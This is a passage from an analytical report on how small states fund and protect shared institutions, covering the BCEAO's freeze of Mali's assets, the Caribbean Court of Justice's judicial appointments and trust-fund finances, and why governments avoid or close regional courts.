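### How the union froze Mali's money

France had no formal part in the decision that did most to damage the BCEAO's neutrality. The members' own presidents took it.

Mali's military rulers, who first seized power in 2020, had promised a presidential election by 27 February 2022. On 31 December 2021 they proposed to hold it at the end of 2026, and a week later they offered the end of 2025. On 9 January 2022, leaders of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a political and trade bloc that then had 15 members, met in Accra and rejected both dates. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2022) lists the penalties, including closed borders, a halt to most trade and a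 freeze on Mali's assets in the region's central banks. ECOWAS exempted food, medicines, fuel and electricity, and said it wanted to restore constitutional rule without harming the population.

ECOWAS does not own the BCEAO. But the monetary union's member countries all belonged to ECOWAS, and their heads of state adopted sanctions on the same day ECOWAS did. Diallo reported for Reuters that the union told all its financial institutions to suspend Mali immediately. Mali's government called the measures illegal in its *Communiqué n°007 du Gouvernement de la Transition* (2022), and later complained that the union had never formally notified it.

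The freeze was powerful because Mali had no alternative to the union's financial institutions. The BCEAO held the government's money and lent to its commercial banks, and Mali borrowed on the union's bond market. Within weeks the government had missed US$31 million in bond payments, and by late March missed payments totaled about US$180 million, according to Reuters' *West African court orders lifting of some sanctions against Mali*.

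The sanctions may also have reduced the BCEAO's ordinary lending to Malian banks. Financial Afrik's *Mali : la BCEAO ferme petitement le robinet d'injection de liquidités* (2022) examined a BCEAO lending operation in January 2022. The total for the region's 93 participating banks rose by nearly CFA 50 billion, to CFA 3,624 billion, while the amount for Mali fell by half. No other country had such a cut. The outlet asked whether the sanctions were the cause but did not establish that they were, and Malian banks may have bid for less.

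The BCEAO had stronger legal protection from political orders than the ECCB, whose ministers can collectively instruct it. Article 4 of the BCEAO's statutes forbids the bank and its staff to seek or accept instructions from governments, union bodies or anyone else in carrying out their duties. The article did not prevent the freeze, perhaps because a governor who cited it would have had to defy the presidents of nearly all the states that own the bank.

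### Two similar cases, two different orders

Mali sued the heads of state in the union's Court of Justice on 15 February 2022. On 24 March the court ordered them to suspend the sanctions until it decided the case, finding that Mali had shown urgency and a serious ground for its challenge. The order had no practical effect (Kouamé 2026, *L'annulation des sanctions contre le Mali*). Regional leaders lifted the economic sanctions in July 2022, after Mali proposed a shorter transition. The union readmitted Mali to its governing bodies a year later (Ahram Online 2023, *Regional monetary union lifts Mali suspension*).

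The union used the bank in the same way after soldiers overthrew Niger's president on 26 July 2023. Four days later, the union's heads of state froze the assets that Niger's government and state companies held at the BCEAO and in commercial banks, and cut Niger's banks off from banks in the other member states. Niger and seven other applicants asked the court for the relief that Mali had won, but the court's president refused on 16 November 2023.

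According to Yougbaré's *De Bamako à Niamey* (2024), the judge held that urgency depended on the general interest as well as on the applicants' situation. He also held that Niger's rulers could not complain of irreparable harm, since they had caused the situation and could end it by moving back towards constitutional government. Yougbaré objects that the judge never said which general interest he meant, or weighed it against the needs of ordinary people in Niger. Yougbaré also faults Niger's lawyers for describing the damage only in broad terms and for referring the judge to another document for their argument that the sanctions were unlawful.

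The court's membership had also changed between the two orders. In early 2023 the heads of state, who were the defendants in the Mali case, appointed five new judges, and a Senegalese judge replaced a Malian one as the court's president. Yougbaré suggests that these changes may have mattered, and that regional leaders' growing impatience after further coups may have too. Either way, a member could not predict whether the court would protect its account at the central bank.

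The mandate dispute was about whether a monetary union may punish a coup. In Niger's case, the union argued that its powers had grown to include politics, peace and security. This argument has some merit, because governments that share a bank may not want it to serve a junta, and a freeze looks mild compared with the military action ECOWAS was threatening.

When the court finally decided Mali's case on 28 January 2026, it held that the heads of state had no power to adopt or endorse economic and financial sanctions, even for political reasons, according to Financial Afrik's *Jurisprudence de la Cour de Justice de l'UEMOA* (2026). Kouamé reads the judgment as confirming that even the heads of state cannot override Article 4. A future governor will therefore have much stronger grounds to refuse a similar order.

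Mali gained very little from the judgment, which came nearly four years after the country sued and three and a half years after the economic sanctions ended. The court annulled the sanctions only from the date of the judgment, to protect measures that the union had already taken, and it ordered no compensation. An association of Ivorian companies nevertheless expects private firms to sue each other over contracts and payments that the sanctions disrupted.

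### Still members in 2026

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, left ECOWAS in January 2025 but stayed in the monetary union. They soon clashed with the other members over who should chair the union's council of finance ministers. The post rotates every two years under Article 11 of the union's treaty, and the three said it was Burkina Faso's turn. When the ministers failed to agree in Lomé in July 2025, the three delegations walked out (Patinvoh, *UEMOA*, 2025). Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, said that autumn that other governments were pushing his country to leave the union and that it might do so.

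The ministers settled the dispute within months. *UEMOA entrusts its presidency to Burkina Faso to consolidate economic integration* (Fall, 2025) reported that they had given Burkina Faso's finance minister, Aboubakar Nacanabo, a two-year term. He chaired the council's meeting in Ouagadougou in July 2026. Mali also remains involved. Journal du Mali's *Réformes UEMOA : 149 textes soumis à la revue annuelle* announced that officials would meet in Bamako in November 2026 to review how Mali applies the union's rules.

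The difficulty of leaving helps explain why the three governments stayed in the monetary union, as it does in the Eastern Caribbean. A country can leave ECOWAS and keep its currency, but if it left the monetary union it would lose both the currency and, under Article 9 of the 2019 agreement, the French guarantee, which the remaining members would keep. Continued membership is therefore weak evidence that the three governments trust the BCEAO again. The bank's current governor, Jean-Claude Kassi Brou, headed ECOWAS's commission in January 2022 and presented the memorandum on Mali at the Accra summit. That doesn't make him partial, but it is awkward for a bank that needs Mali's confidence.

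At the July 2026 meeting, the ministers also approved the start of a regional financial stability fund to help protect member states from financial risks. A government in trouble could come to depend on the fund, and the other members would then have one more thing they could withhold from that government.

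## How is the Caribbean Court of Justice paid for, and who chooses its judges?

The Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) opened in Port of Spain in 2005 to serve the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of mostly small states. It interprets the bloc's treaty for every state that joined the court, and it is the final court of appeal for the five that have chosen this. The founders worried that governments would pressure the judges, so they set up an independent commission to choose the judges and an endowment to pay them.

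In West Africa, heads of state appointed five judges to the monetary union's court while it was hearing a case against them. Caribbean heads of government could not appoint judges to the CCJ in this way, though they could let the court run out of money.

### Who sits on the appointments commission

The Regional Judicial and Legal Services Commission has 11 seats. CARICOM's *Agreement Establishing the Caribbean Court of Justice*, which 12 states have signed, divides them as follows:

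| Seats | Who fills or nominates them |
|---|---|
| 1 | The court's President, who chairs the Commission |
| 2 | Two regional bar associations, jointly |
| 2 | The members' national bar associations, jointly |
| 2 | Law school deans and the chair of the regional Council of Legal Education, jointly |
| 2 (civil society) | The heads of CARICOM's secretariat and of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, jointly |
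| 1 | The chair of one member's judicial service commission, in rotation |
| 1 | The chair of one member's public service commission, in rotation |

Ministers do not nominate commissioners, but governments have some indirect influence over only four of the 11 seats. They choose the two officials who nominate the civil society commissioners, and they often have a say in who leads their national commissions. Commissioners serve for three years, can serve a second term and may not take outside instructions. If a nominating body does not act within 30 days of a written request, the heads of the members' judiciaries nominate someone instead, so a body cannot keep a seat empty by failing to act.

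The arrangement gives lawyers a lot of influence. Bar associations nominate four commissioners, and some of their members will later argue cases before judges those commissioners chose. This is probably less dangerous than control by ministers, but it could make the Commission slow to appoint judges lawyers dislike.

The Regional Judicial and Legal Services Commission also cannot represent 12 states evenly with 11 seats. Its annual report for 2024 lists three Jamaicans among the 11 commissioners at the end of the year and nobody from Barbados, Guyana or Suriname. Barbados and Guyana send their final appeals to the court, while Jamaica does not. The Commission's chairman called Suriname's absence "increasingly stark", and the Commission has started work on amending the rotation among judicial service commissions.

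### How judges gain and lose office

A candidate needs at least five years as a judge of a superior court, or 15 years of practising or teaching law. The experience can come from elsewhere in the Commonwealth, which helps because the region has few senior lawyers and even fewer without ties to local politicians. *Appreciating the CCJ* (Blake, 2026) counts 16 judges so far, from ten countries including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

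The Commission advertises each vacancy and interviews a shortlist of applicants. Thirteen people from nine countries applied to replace Andrew Burgess, who was due to retire in April 2025, and the Commission interviewed four of them in person. It planned to keep a ranked list of candidates from the same round in case another judge left that year. Thirteen applicants is not many for one of the region's most senior legal posts, so specialists may be scarce even when a whole region recruits together.

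The rules for the President differ from those for the other judges:

| | President | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Three-quarters of the member states, on the Commission's recommendation | A majority of all 11 commissioners |
| Term | Seven years, not renewable, or until age 72 | Until age 72, with a possible extension to 75 |
| Grounds for removal | Inability or misbehaviour | Inability or misbehaviour |
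| Who can start a removal | At least three heads of government, acting together | The Commission |
| Who investigates | A tribunal of at least three serving or former judges, chosen by the heads of government | A similar tribunal, chosen by the Commission |
| Who decides | Three-quarters of the member states, if the tribunal and the Commission both advise removal | A majority of all 11 commissioners, if the tribunal advises removal |

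A new President needs the support of nine of the 12 member governments, so four governments could keep the post vacant. The longest-serving judge would then act as President. Blake, a former assistant secretary-general of CARICOM, explains that the heads of government can reject the Commission's candidate but cannot put forward their own.

The President's term is not renewable, so the President, unlike a Governor of the ECCB, does not need to seek governments' support for a second one. The other judges face a milder form of this pressure, because the Commission, which the President chairs, can extend their tenure to age 75. Blake describes the extension as a temporary measure until the court has its full bench of ten.

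Blake also reports that Germany's development agency, in a review announced in January 2020, endorsed the court's design and the Commission's selection process but noted a gender imbalance among the judges.

### A dispute inside the court

The founders concentrated on pressure from governments and gave less thought to disputes among the judges. In the summer of 2026, fellow judges made the unproven allegation that the President, Winston Anderson, had arranged panels to produce predetermined outcomes. Jamaica Gleaner's *CCJ President Anderson rejects allegations of panel manipulation, internal tensions* (2026) reported that he strongly denied this and condemned the leak of confidential court communications. He also ordered all the judges to sit together on every case. An editorial, Jamaica Gleaner's *CCJ* (2026), argued that this order removed any basis for the accusation. In October, Grenada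 Chronicle's *CCJ Crisis Deepens* (2026) reported a further unproven allegation, by another sitting judge, that he had abused his authority.

The founding agreement offers no easy way to resolve judges' complaints about the President, whatever their merits. It lets the President decide how the court divides into panels and appoint the judges who hear treaty cases. The Commission can discipline every judge except the President. Only heads of government can start an inquiry that might remove a President, so judges with a serious complaint would have to take it to politicians, whom the founders had tried to keep out of the court's affairs. If the inquiry advised removal, the Commission would then have to make its own recommendation. The agreement does not exclude the President from that discussion, but the Commission could, since it sets its own procedure and has a deputy chair.

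### A loan that pays for a court

To fund the court, the Caribbean Development Bank raised about US$100 million and lent it to the member states. Each member borrowed in proportion to its share of the CARICOM secretariat's budget, so the larger economies took on far more of the debt than the smallest islands. The money went into a trust fund, which invests it and pays the court's expenses.

Under this arrangement, the court received its capital at the start, and the governments owed the money to the bank. A government angry about a ruling could stop repaying its loan, but that would harm its standing with a lender it needs and would not reduce the court's funds.

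The CCJ Trust Fund's *Annual Report 2024* records where the rest of the capital came from. The members added US$4 million in 2006. The Bahamas, which has not joined the court, gave US$9.16 million in yearly instalments that ended in 2014, on condition that the money would count as its contribution if it joined.

Nine trustees run the fund. Under the rules on the Caribbean Court of Justice's *CCJ Trust Fund* page, each of these office-holders either serves as a trustee or nominates one:

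- the Secretary-General of CARICOM
- the Vice-Chancellor of the University of the West Indies
- the chair of the conference of heads of the members' judiciaries
- the heads of regional associations of insurers, banks, accountants, lawyers, businesses and trade unions

The trustees elect their own chair and hire the investment managers. The member governments approve the investment guidelines and financial regulations but do not pick the investments. The fund may accept donations only if every member agrees, which makes it hard for an outside donor to gain the kind of influence that France had over the CFA franc banks.

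Every two years the court sends the trustees a budget, and they release the money in quarterly payments. The budget for 2025 and 2026 was US$14.65 million, or about US$7.3 million a year, slightly less than the previous budget. The court has been looking for savings, and in 2024 the Commission let judges work remotely partly for that reason.

### What the fund has earned and spent

The fund's accounts from April 2005 to December 2024 come to this:

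| | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Contributions received | 114.1 |
| Investment income, after managers' fees | +91.3 |
| The fund's own running costs | −11.5 |
| Payments to the court and the Commission | −121.5 |
| Money returned by the court, mostly for staff pensions | +4.7 |
| Balance at the end of 2024 | 77.1 |

The fund has therefore paid out more than it ever received in contributions. This alone does not show that the fund is failing, because an endowment is meant to pay out its earnings every year. A US$100 million fund that paid out US$4 million a year would have paid out US$100 million after 25 years, and could still have all its capital.

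The fall in the balance is more worrying, because a smaller fund earns less at the same rate of return. The fund also holds US$6.6 million for court staff pensions, which leaves US$70.5 million. Another US$9.8 million is set aside for judges' pensions, leaving US$60.7 million for everything else.

The fund's decline has sped up. Jamaica's prime minister put the balance at US$100.4 million at the end of 2014 (Jamaica Gleaner, 2015), almost exactly where it had started. Until then, new contributions had covered much of the gap between the court's spending and the fund's earnings. Over the next ten years the balance fell by US$23 million, even though the yearly returns in the annual report average 6.8% for that decade, compared with 5.0% up to 2014. The decline sped up because contributions had stopped and the court was spending more than the fund earned, not because returns were poor.

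The court's leaders have sometimes understated the fall in the trust fund. According to Antigua News Room's *CCJ Trust Fund declines*, Adrian Saunders, Anderson's predecessor as President, said the capital had "only been reduced by $15 million" when about US$85 million remained. He counted from the original US$100 million and left out later contributions.

In 2024 the fund earned 11.8%, twice its long-run average of 5.9% a year, but its balance rose by only 1.4%. Assuming inflation of 2.5%, the fund shrank in real terms even in one of its better years.

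### How large should the endowment be?

A simple rule gives the size of an endowment that can last indefinitely. Suppose a fund of size *E* earns a return *r* while prices rise at a rate *i*. It earns *rE* in a year, but it has to keep *iE* of this so that next year's fund can buy as much as this year's. It can spend the rest, (*r* − *i*)*E*. To cover yearly spending of *S*, the fund therefore needs

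*E* = *S* / (*r* − *i*).

The endowment needed equals yearly spending divided by the rate of return after inflation. This rule applies to any body funded by its investment returns, including an AI testing unit funded that way.

In 2024 the fund paid the court and the Commission US$7.1 million and spent US$0.4 million on its own administration, for a total of about US$7.5 million. With the long-run return of 5.9% and an assumed inflation rate of 2.5%, the CCJ needs 7.5 ÷ 0.034, or about US$220 million. This is nearly three times what it has. Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

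| Assumption changed | Yearly spending (US$ million) | Return | Inflation | Endowment needed (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 221 |
| Lower inflation | 7.5 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 192 |
| Higher inflation | 7.5 | 5.9% | 3.0% | 259 |
| Better returns | 7.5 | 7.0% | 2.5% | 167 |
| Worse returns | 7.5 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 300 |
| A cheaper court | 6.0 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 176 |
| A busier court | 10.0 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 294 |

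Even in the most favourable row, the fund would need more than twice its present balance. The rule also assumes the same return every year, but the fund lost money in five of its first 19 full years, including 19.5% in 2008. Early losses do lasting damage because a fund must keep paying bills while its investments are down. A careful founder would therefore add a margin to these figures.

On the same assumptions, the fund's US$77.1 million can support spending of about US$2.6 million a year forever, roughly a third of what the court costs. The fund was probably too small from the beginning. The original US$100 million would have supported US$3.4 million a year, and the founders planned to spend US$12 million of it on the first two years and invest the rest. To pay for today's court from the remaining US$88 million, the trustees would need to earn about 8.5% a year above inflation, which few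 large endowments manage for long.

How long the fund will last depends mostly on the court's spending. If the US$70.5 million left after staff pensions earns 5.9% a year and the court's costs rise with inflation at 2.5%, the money runs out in about 2036. If the court instead holds its spending flat in dollars, as it has roughly done lately, the fund lasts until about 2039. Both dates are calculated from assumed steady rates, and one very good or very bad year in the markets could shift them considerably.

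The trustees also seem to expect the fund to last only a limited time. The annual report still gives the aim as funding the court "in perpetuity", but it says the fund has stopped making new private equity investments, which typically tie up money for about ten years, because of the "estimated longevity of the portfolio under projected payout ratios".

### What pressure can governments still apply?

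The court's website describes the CCJ as the only court of its kind that is "financially independent of the largesse of governments". This is largely true day to day. Governments that share a court can find it hard to resist interfering with its budget, but no parliament votes on the CCJ's budget each year, and no finance minister can cut it after an unwelcome judgment.

The claim weakens as the balance falls. Under the Parliament of Guyana's *Caribbean Court of Justice Trust Fund Agreement* (2004), the trustees must review at least once every two years whether the fund has enough money. If it does not, the members "shall make additional contributions" in the same proportions as before. No member has paid anything since 2006, although this is worded as a firm duty. The trustees approved the 2024 accounts in October 2025 and reported no new contributions and no material events since the year's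 end.

Raising the fund from US$77 million to US$220 million would take US$143 million, more than the members first borrowed. A member with a 2% share would owe US$2.9 million, and one with a 25% share would owe almost US$36 million (both shares are hypothetical). A single large member could delay the plan, perhaps while a case against it was before the court. If the members never topped up the fund, the founding agreement would still oblige them to pay the court's expenses. The court would then depend on regular payments from a dozen treasuries, as it would have without the fund. To reduce this risk, the agreement makes contributions a standing charge on public revenue, so they don't need a yearly vote, but a government short of cash can still pay late.

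Some people in the region have doubted that the court should get more money. When a senior CCJ judge asked for extra funds in 2014, *Senior CCJ judge calls for more funds for the court* (2014), a letter in Stabroek News, pointed out that only three countries then sent the court their final appeals and that it was not working at full capacity. In Jamaica's parliament a year later, the former justice minister Delroy Chuck said he had "great concern" about whether the fund could last. The first objection suggests that the court has enough money and the second that it may not, but either could give a reluctant government a respectable reason not to pay. Because the endowment pays for the court however many states use it, governments that send the court no appeals would also have to contribute to a top-up.

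Judges' pay gives governments a smaller way to put pressure on the court. The Commission sets it, but only with the approval of the heads of government. CARICOM's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the Caribbean Court of Justice*, signed in 2005, kept this requirement and a ban on worsening a judge's terms while in office. Governments therefore cannot cut a sitting judge's salary, but they can refuse to raise it. At 2.5% inflation, a salary frozen for ten years loses about 22% of its purchasing power. Governments can also approve worse terms for future judges, which might discourage good candidates. Either measure would affect the judges as a group, so it would be a clumsy way to punish one ruling.

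Governments would find it hardest to rewrite the treaty. As at the ECCB, an amendment takes effect only after every member has ratified it. One government can therefore block an amendment that would weaken the Commission or the judges' tenure, but it can also block one that would rotate seats more fairly or create a new way to handle complaints against a President. A member that wants to leave must give five years' notice and still meet its financial obligations, so it cannot escape a pending case by withdrawing.

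## Why do states limit, avoid or close the courts they share?

Only five of the 12 members of the Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) use it as their final court of appeal, though all 12 are responsible for its costs. Some of the others face constitutional obstacles to doing so, and some of their politicians and voters may doubt that the court is independent. Some African governments have turned against a shared court because they disliked a particular ruling, and Southern African leaders shut their tribunal down.

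### Two roles, one of them optional

The Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) has compulsory and exclusive jurisdiction over CARICOM's treaty, the Revised Treaty of Chaguaramas, according to the court's *About the CCJ*. This jurisdiction covers the 12 states in CARICOM's single market, which cannot opt out.

Member states can choose whether to use the Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) as their final court of appeal in civil and criminal cases. Barbados and Guyana did so in 2005, Belize in 2010, Dominica in 2015 and Saint Lucia in 2023. Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Jamaica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago still send their final appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which draws on the judges of the UK Supreme Court. The Bahamas, which has not joined the CCJ, does the same. Suriname, whose legal system is Dutch in origin,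 uses its own courts.

Most members have declined to make the Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) their final court of appeal, the role its first advocates had in mind. Pollard, in *The Caribbean Court of Justice*, recounts that Jamaica's delegation proposed a regional court in 1970 to replace the Privy Council. A committee of the region's bar associations, set up in 1972, recommended adding the treaty role. Trinidad and Tobago hosts the CCJ, yet it had the most appeals to the Privy Council for the fifth year running, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *T&T recorded as country with most appeals to Privy Council* (2026).

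Governments can also consult the CCJ on the treaty without committing to anything. In July 2026, CARICOM's leaders asked it for an advisory opinion on the disputed reappointment of their secretary-general. Lopez (2026) pointed out in *Caribbean Leaders Sent Their Biggest Dispute to a Court* that the opinion will not be binding.

### Constitutional obstacles

A government that wants to leave the Privy Council usually has to amend its constitution, and in some countries that requires a referendum. Three governments have held one, Grenada's twice, and all of them lost. Each needed two-thirds of the votes:

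| Referendum | What voters decided | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, November 2009 | A new constitution that would also have removed the British monarch | About 44% |
| Grenada, November 2016 | The CCJ, as one of seven proposals | About 43% |
| Grenada, November 2018 | The CCJ alone | About 45% |
| Antigua and Barbuda, November 2018 | The CCJ alone | About 48% |

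The two-thirds rule did not decide any of these votes, because no proposal won even half the vote. It is also hard to tell from the results why people voted no. Vincentians were voting on a whole constitution, and no more than about a third of registered voters took part in the 2016 and 2018 referendums. Some of these voters may have been voting against the government that held the referendum.

Saint Lucia joined without a referendum. Its constitution does not require one for a change that implements an agreement with Britain about appeals, so a special majority in parliament was enough. Dominica had taken a similar route. This is faster than holding a referendum, but it does not show whether Saint Lucians would have approved the change.

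Jamaica has a different obstacle. The Gleaner's *Chuck, CCJ and Sir Shridath* (2026) explains that simple majorities in both houses of parliament can end appeals to the Privy Council in London. But the Privy Council ruled that if parliament places a new court above Jamaica's Court of Appeal, it must protect that court in the constitution, which takes two-thirds of each house. The government then needs at least one opposition vote in the Senate. An attempt to adopt the CCJ in the early 2000s failed because of this requirement. The opposition now wants the CCJ, so the change would probably pass if the government wanted it too.

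### Jamaica's choice in 2026

Jamaica's main parties agree that the country should become a republic but disagree about which court should hear its final appeals. Removing the monarch requires a two-thirds majority in both houses and a referendum. The opposition People's National Party will support the change only if Jamaica adopts the CCJ as its final court at the same time.

The justice minister, Delroy Chuck, told parliament in June that the final court must be Jamaican, though he would not mind if five Caribbean judges sat on it. Jamaica Observer's *Final court should be Jamaican, not Caribbean* (2026) reported in October that he called this the government's position and accused the opposition of using the CCJ to delay constitutional reform. The opposition leader, Mark Golding, rejected the accusation and said there was no alternative to the CCJ, according to Jamaica Observer's *There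 is no alternative to the CCJ, says Golding* (2026).

Chuck's case rests partly on sovereignty, since a country that gives up a foreign final court may reasonably want to design the next one itself. He also appealed to an older fear by implying that the late Caribbean statesman Shridath Ramphal saw the CCJ as a way to revive the West Indies Federation, which collapsed after Jamaica left. The Gleaner disputed this account and thought Chuck was exploiting old emotions.

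Supporters of the CCJ mostly argue that it is cheaper and easier to reach than the Privy Council. Comissiong (2026), in *The Caribbean Court of Justice explained*, cites estimates that a civil appeal to the Privy Council costs a Caribbean litigant between US$57,000 and US$87,000. Blake gives the CCJ's fee for filing a notice of appeal in 2015 as US$60. These figures are not directly comparable, because only the Privy Council estimates include lawyers and travel. Comissiong is also an enthusiastic advocate who compares the CCJ's shrinking trust fund to Fort Knox. Still, the difference in cost is probably large, since the CCJ hears cases by video and sometimes travels to the litigants.

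A Jamaican final court could be just as cheap to reach, but it would cost the government more because Jamaica would have to pay for it on top of its obligations to the CCJ. Jamaica would also have to find judges who are senior enough to overrule the Court of Appeal and have no close ties to the politicians and businesses whose cases they hear. Chuck's offer to include Caribbean judges would help with this, but it would bring his proposal closer to the regional court he opposes.

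Few people in this debate openly defend the Privy Council. Pollard, a CCJ judge, recalls that one or two policymakers thought it might reassure foreign investors. He answers that the Privy Council rarely overturns the region's civil judgments, and that large investors normally write international arbitration into their contracts.

### Do people doubt the court's independence?

Blake recalls that the region's lawyers raised this doubt before the court existed. Some critics also feared that it would be a "hanging court". Several governments resented a 1993 Privy Council ruling against long delays on death row, which had made executions much harder. The fear turned out to be mistaken, at least in the CCJ's first major death penalty case in 2006, when the court upheld a decision to spare two Barbadian prisoners from execution.

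The leaked emails of August 2026, which contain unproven allegations about the court's President, have given opponents a new argument. In The Gleaner's *CCJ leaks won't sway PNP* (2026), Golding took the emails as evidence that the judges speak their minds. Marlene Malahoo Forte, a former co-chair of Jamaica's Constitutional Reform Committee, thought the leak had already hurt the court's public image. Lloyd Barnett, a former deputy chair of the commission that appoints the judges, saw "a lot of smoke without any true fire" but expected opponents to use it. *JFJ backs CCJ move despite controversy, calls for probe* (Williams, 2026) reports that the rights group Jamaicans for Justice still wants Jamaica to join and has called for an inquiry.

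The court's response may do more damage than the emails, because people deciding whether to trust it with their final appeals will want to know how it handles complaints about itself. After a second leak, The Gleaner's *Who has it in for the CCJ?* (2026) complained in October that neither the President nor the commission had formally said whether or how an investigation had gone ahead.

But the leaks cannot explain why most members have stayed away, because they had already done so for two decades. Jamaica's prime minister had also said two years before the leaks that he preferred a national court. The allegations don't involve pressure from governments either, and Comissiong points out that the CCJ has often ruled against governments. One of its best-known such rulings came in a case a single traveller brought against Barbados.

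### What happened when Barbados lost

Shanique Myrie, a 23-year-old Jamaican, landed in Barbados on 14 March 2011. One immigration officer saw no reason to refuse her entry, but others questioned her again and accused her of lying and carrying drugs. By her account, they insulted Jamaicans and subjected her to a body cavity search. Officials held her overnight in a cell and deported her the next day. The Barbadian authorities dismissed her complaint as baseless, so she sued in the CCJ, and Jamaica's government joined the case on her side.

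In 2007, the heads of government agreed that CARICOM nationals could enter one another's countries. In October 2013, the Caribbean Court of Justice treated that agreement as binding law and held that CARICOM nationals may enter without harassment and stay for up to six months (Caribbean Court of Justice, 2013). A state can turn away someone "undesirable" or likely to need public funds, but it has to prove its reasons. The court's digest *Shanique Myrie v The State of Barbados* (2021) summarises the test as whether the person poses a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Barbados said Myrie had lied about who her host was, but the judges found that this was not enough to refuse her entry.

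The court also rejected parts of her case. It found too little evidence that officials had discriminated against her because of her nationality. It said it had no power to decide whether Barbados had broken international human rights treaties, although it would consider human rights principles when interpreting CARICOM's law.

The judges awarded Myrie 77,240 Barbados dollars (about US$38,600) and her legal costs. Barbados was slow to pay. Its prime minister blamed the delay on unsettled legal costs, according to Stabroek News' *Barbados to honour Myrie ruling* (2014), and Myrie threatened to go back to court. In June 2014, more than eight months after the judgment, the attorney general said the money should have reached her lawyer's account, according to Nation News' *Myrie paid* (2014). Myrie told the newspaper she had not heard about it.

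Jamaica's foreign minister remarked at the time that the CCJ had no real powers to enforce its judgments. West African leaders had little to fear from ignoring their court's order on Mali, and Barbados might have ignored the CCJ's ruling just as safely. But the sum was small, and refusing to pay would have embarrassed a government that relied on the CCJ for its own final appeals. The case is therefore good evidence that the court can bind a government on a modest matter, but weaker evidence of what a government would do if a ruling threatened its central policy.

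### How southern Africa closed its tribunal

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), whose members include South Africa, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is not mainly a group of small states. But its tribunal resembled the treaty side of the CCJ, and private people could sue governments there after trying their national courts. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) traces this design partly to European donors, who doubted the region could integrate without a credible way to settle disputes.

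The tribunal's first major case concerned the seizure of white-owned farmland, the best-known policy of Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe. A small number of white farmers still owned the country's best land after independence. One of them, Michael Campbell, sued in 2007, and 77 others joined him. Zimbabwe argued that the tribunal could not apply the SADC treaty's general references to human rights until the members adopted a separate protocol. The judges heard the case anyway, though Alter and colleagues think they could reasonably have declined it on this ground.

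In November 2008 the judges ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice, discriminated against them by race and failed to pay fair compensation. They accepted that a government could redistribute land to poor and landless people, but found that most of the land had gone to members of the ruling party. One judge disagreed about discrimination, arguing that any land reform would mainly affect white people because they owned most of the farmland. The court told Zimbabwe to protect the farmers who were still on their land and compensate the rest.

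Mugabe called the decision "absolute nonsense". The dispute then moved from the farms to the tribunal's own right to exist:

- In June 2009 the tribunal held Zimbabwe in contempt and reported it to the summit of SADC leaders, which had the power to impose sanctions.
- Zimbabwe's justice minister answered with a 42-page memorandum. He argued that the tribunal had never legally existed, because two-thirds of the members had not ratified its protocol. The common view was that the leaders' adoption of the protocol had been enough.
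- In July 2010 the tribunal reported Zimbabwe to the summit again.
- In August 2010 the leaders ordered a review of the tribunal, which stopped taking new cases. They later let judges' terms expire without replacing them.
- In 2014 they signed a protocol for a new tribunal that could hear only disputes between member states.

Under the 2014 protocol, a farmer like Campbell could not sue. He would have to persuade another government to bring the case for him, and governments are often reluctant to sue their neighbours. Even in Myrie's case, Jamaica supported her claim but did not start its own. Some southern Africans fought the change, and in 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's president had acted unconstitutionally by taking part in the suspension and signing the protocol.

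The leaders stopped the tribunal by leaving its seats empty, well before they agreed on new rules. CARICOM's leaders could not easily do the same to the Caribbean Court of Justice, because an independent commission appoints every judge except the President.

### Why other courts survived

Kenya tried to abolish the East African Court of Justice in 2006. The court had temporarily blocked Kenya's nominees to a regional assembly because the government had shared out the seats among political parties instead of holding the election the treaty required. Uganda and Tanzania, then the only other members, refused to close the court. Kenya then tried and failed to force the court's two Kenyan judges off the case.

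Kenya's third attempt, to change the treaty, was more successful. The three presidents approved its amendments on 14 December 2006, 17 days after the ruling. The amendments created an appeals division, added grounds for removing judges and gave private litigants two months to challenge a government's action. The court later found that the members had broken the treaty by shutting the public out of the process, but it left the amendments in place. Since then, several credible human rights claims have failed because of the two-month limit. Requiring every member to agree probably protects a court less when there are only three members.

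Kenya still obeyed the original ruling. It failed to win its neighbours' support for evading the judgment and held new elections to the assembly in May 2007.

The Gambia tried a similar campaign in West Africa and failed. In 2008 the ECOWAS court, which is separate from the monetary union's court, found the government responsible for torturing a journalist. In 2009, while a second journalist's case was pending, The Gambia proposed six limits on the court's human rights work. Eleven campaign groups objected publicly, and officials at the ECOWAS commission alerted lawyers and rights groups. Legal experts and justice ministers from across the region rejected the plan.

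Alter and colleagues argue that the outcome of a government's campaign against a shared court depends more on the court's allies than on the government's power, the court's design or the subject of the case. Formal changes usually need every member's consent, so a government that wants quick results has to go around the normal procedures. Officials, lawyers' associations and regional parliaments can slow it down and give the court's supporters time to organise.

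This is plausible, but three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The Gambia had little influence in its region, as Alter and colleagues acknowledge, while many southern Africans admired Mugabe for ending white minority rule. A ruling in favour of white landowners was harder to defend in public than one in favour of a tortured journalist. The ECOWAS court's allies could protect its powers without getting governments to obey its rulings. By 2016, The Gambia still had not complied with the court's judgments in favour of either journalist.

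## How does joint purchasing of medicines survive late payment and unequal demand?

The Gambia could ignore a regional court for years with few consequences, but a government that ignores its medicine bills risks losing the next shipment its hospitals need. The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), a bloc of small islands, has run a joint medicine-buying service since 1986, and some members have often paid it late. The service has coped largely because members put up money in advance and agreed to buy contracted products only through it. Members also need much the same medicines, which helps.

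The service's nine members are the British Virgin Islands and the eight governments that share the ECCB. The US aid agency paid for the first few years. By 1990 the service's own fees covered its costs, according to The Voice's *Forty Years of Regional Integration in Action*.

### One buying cycle

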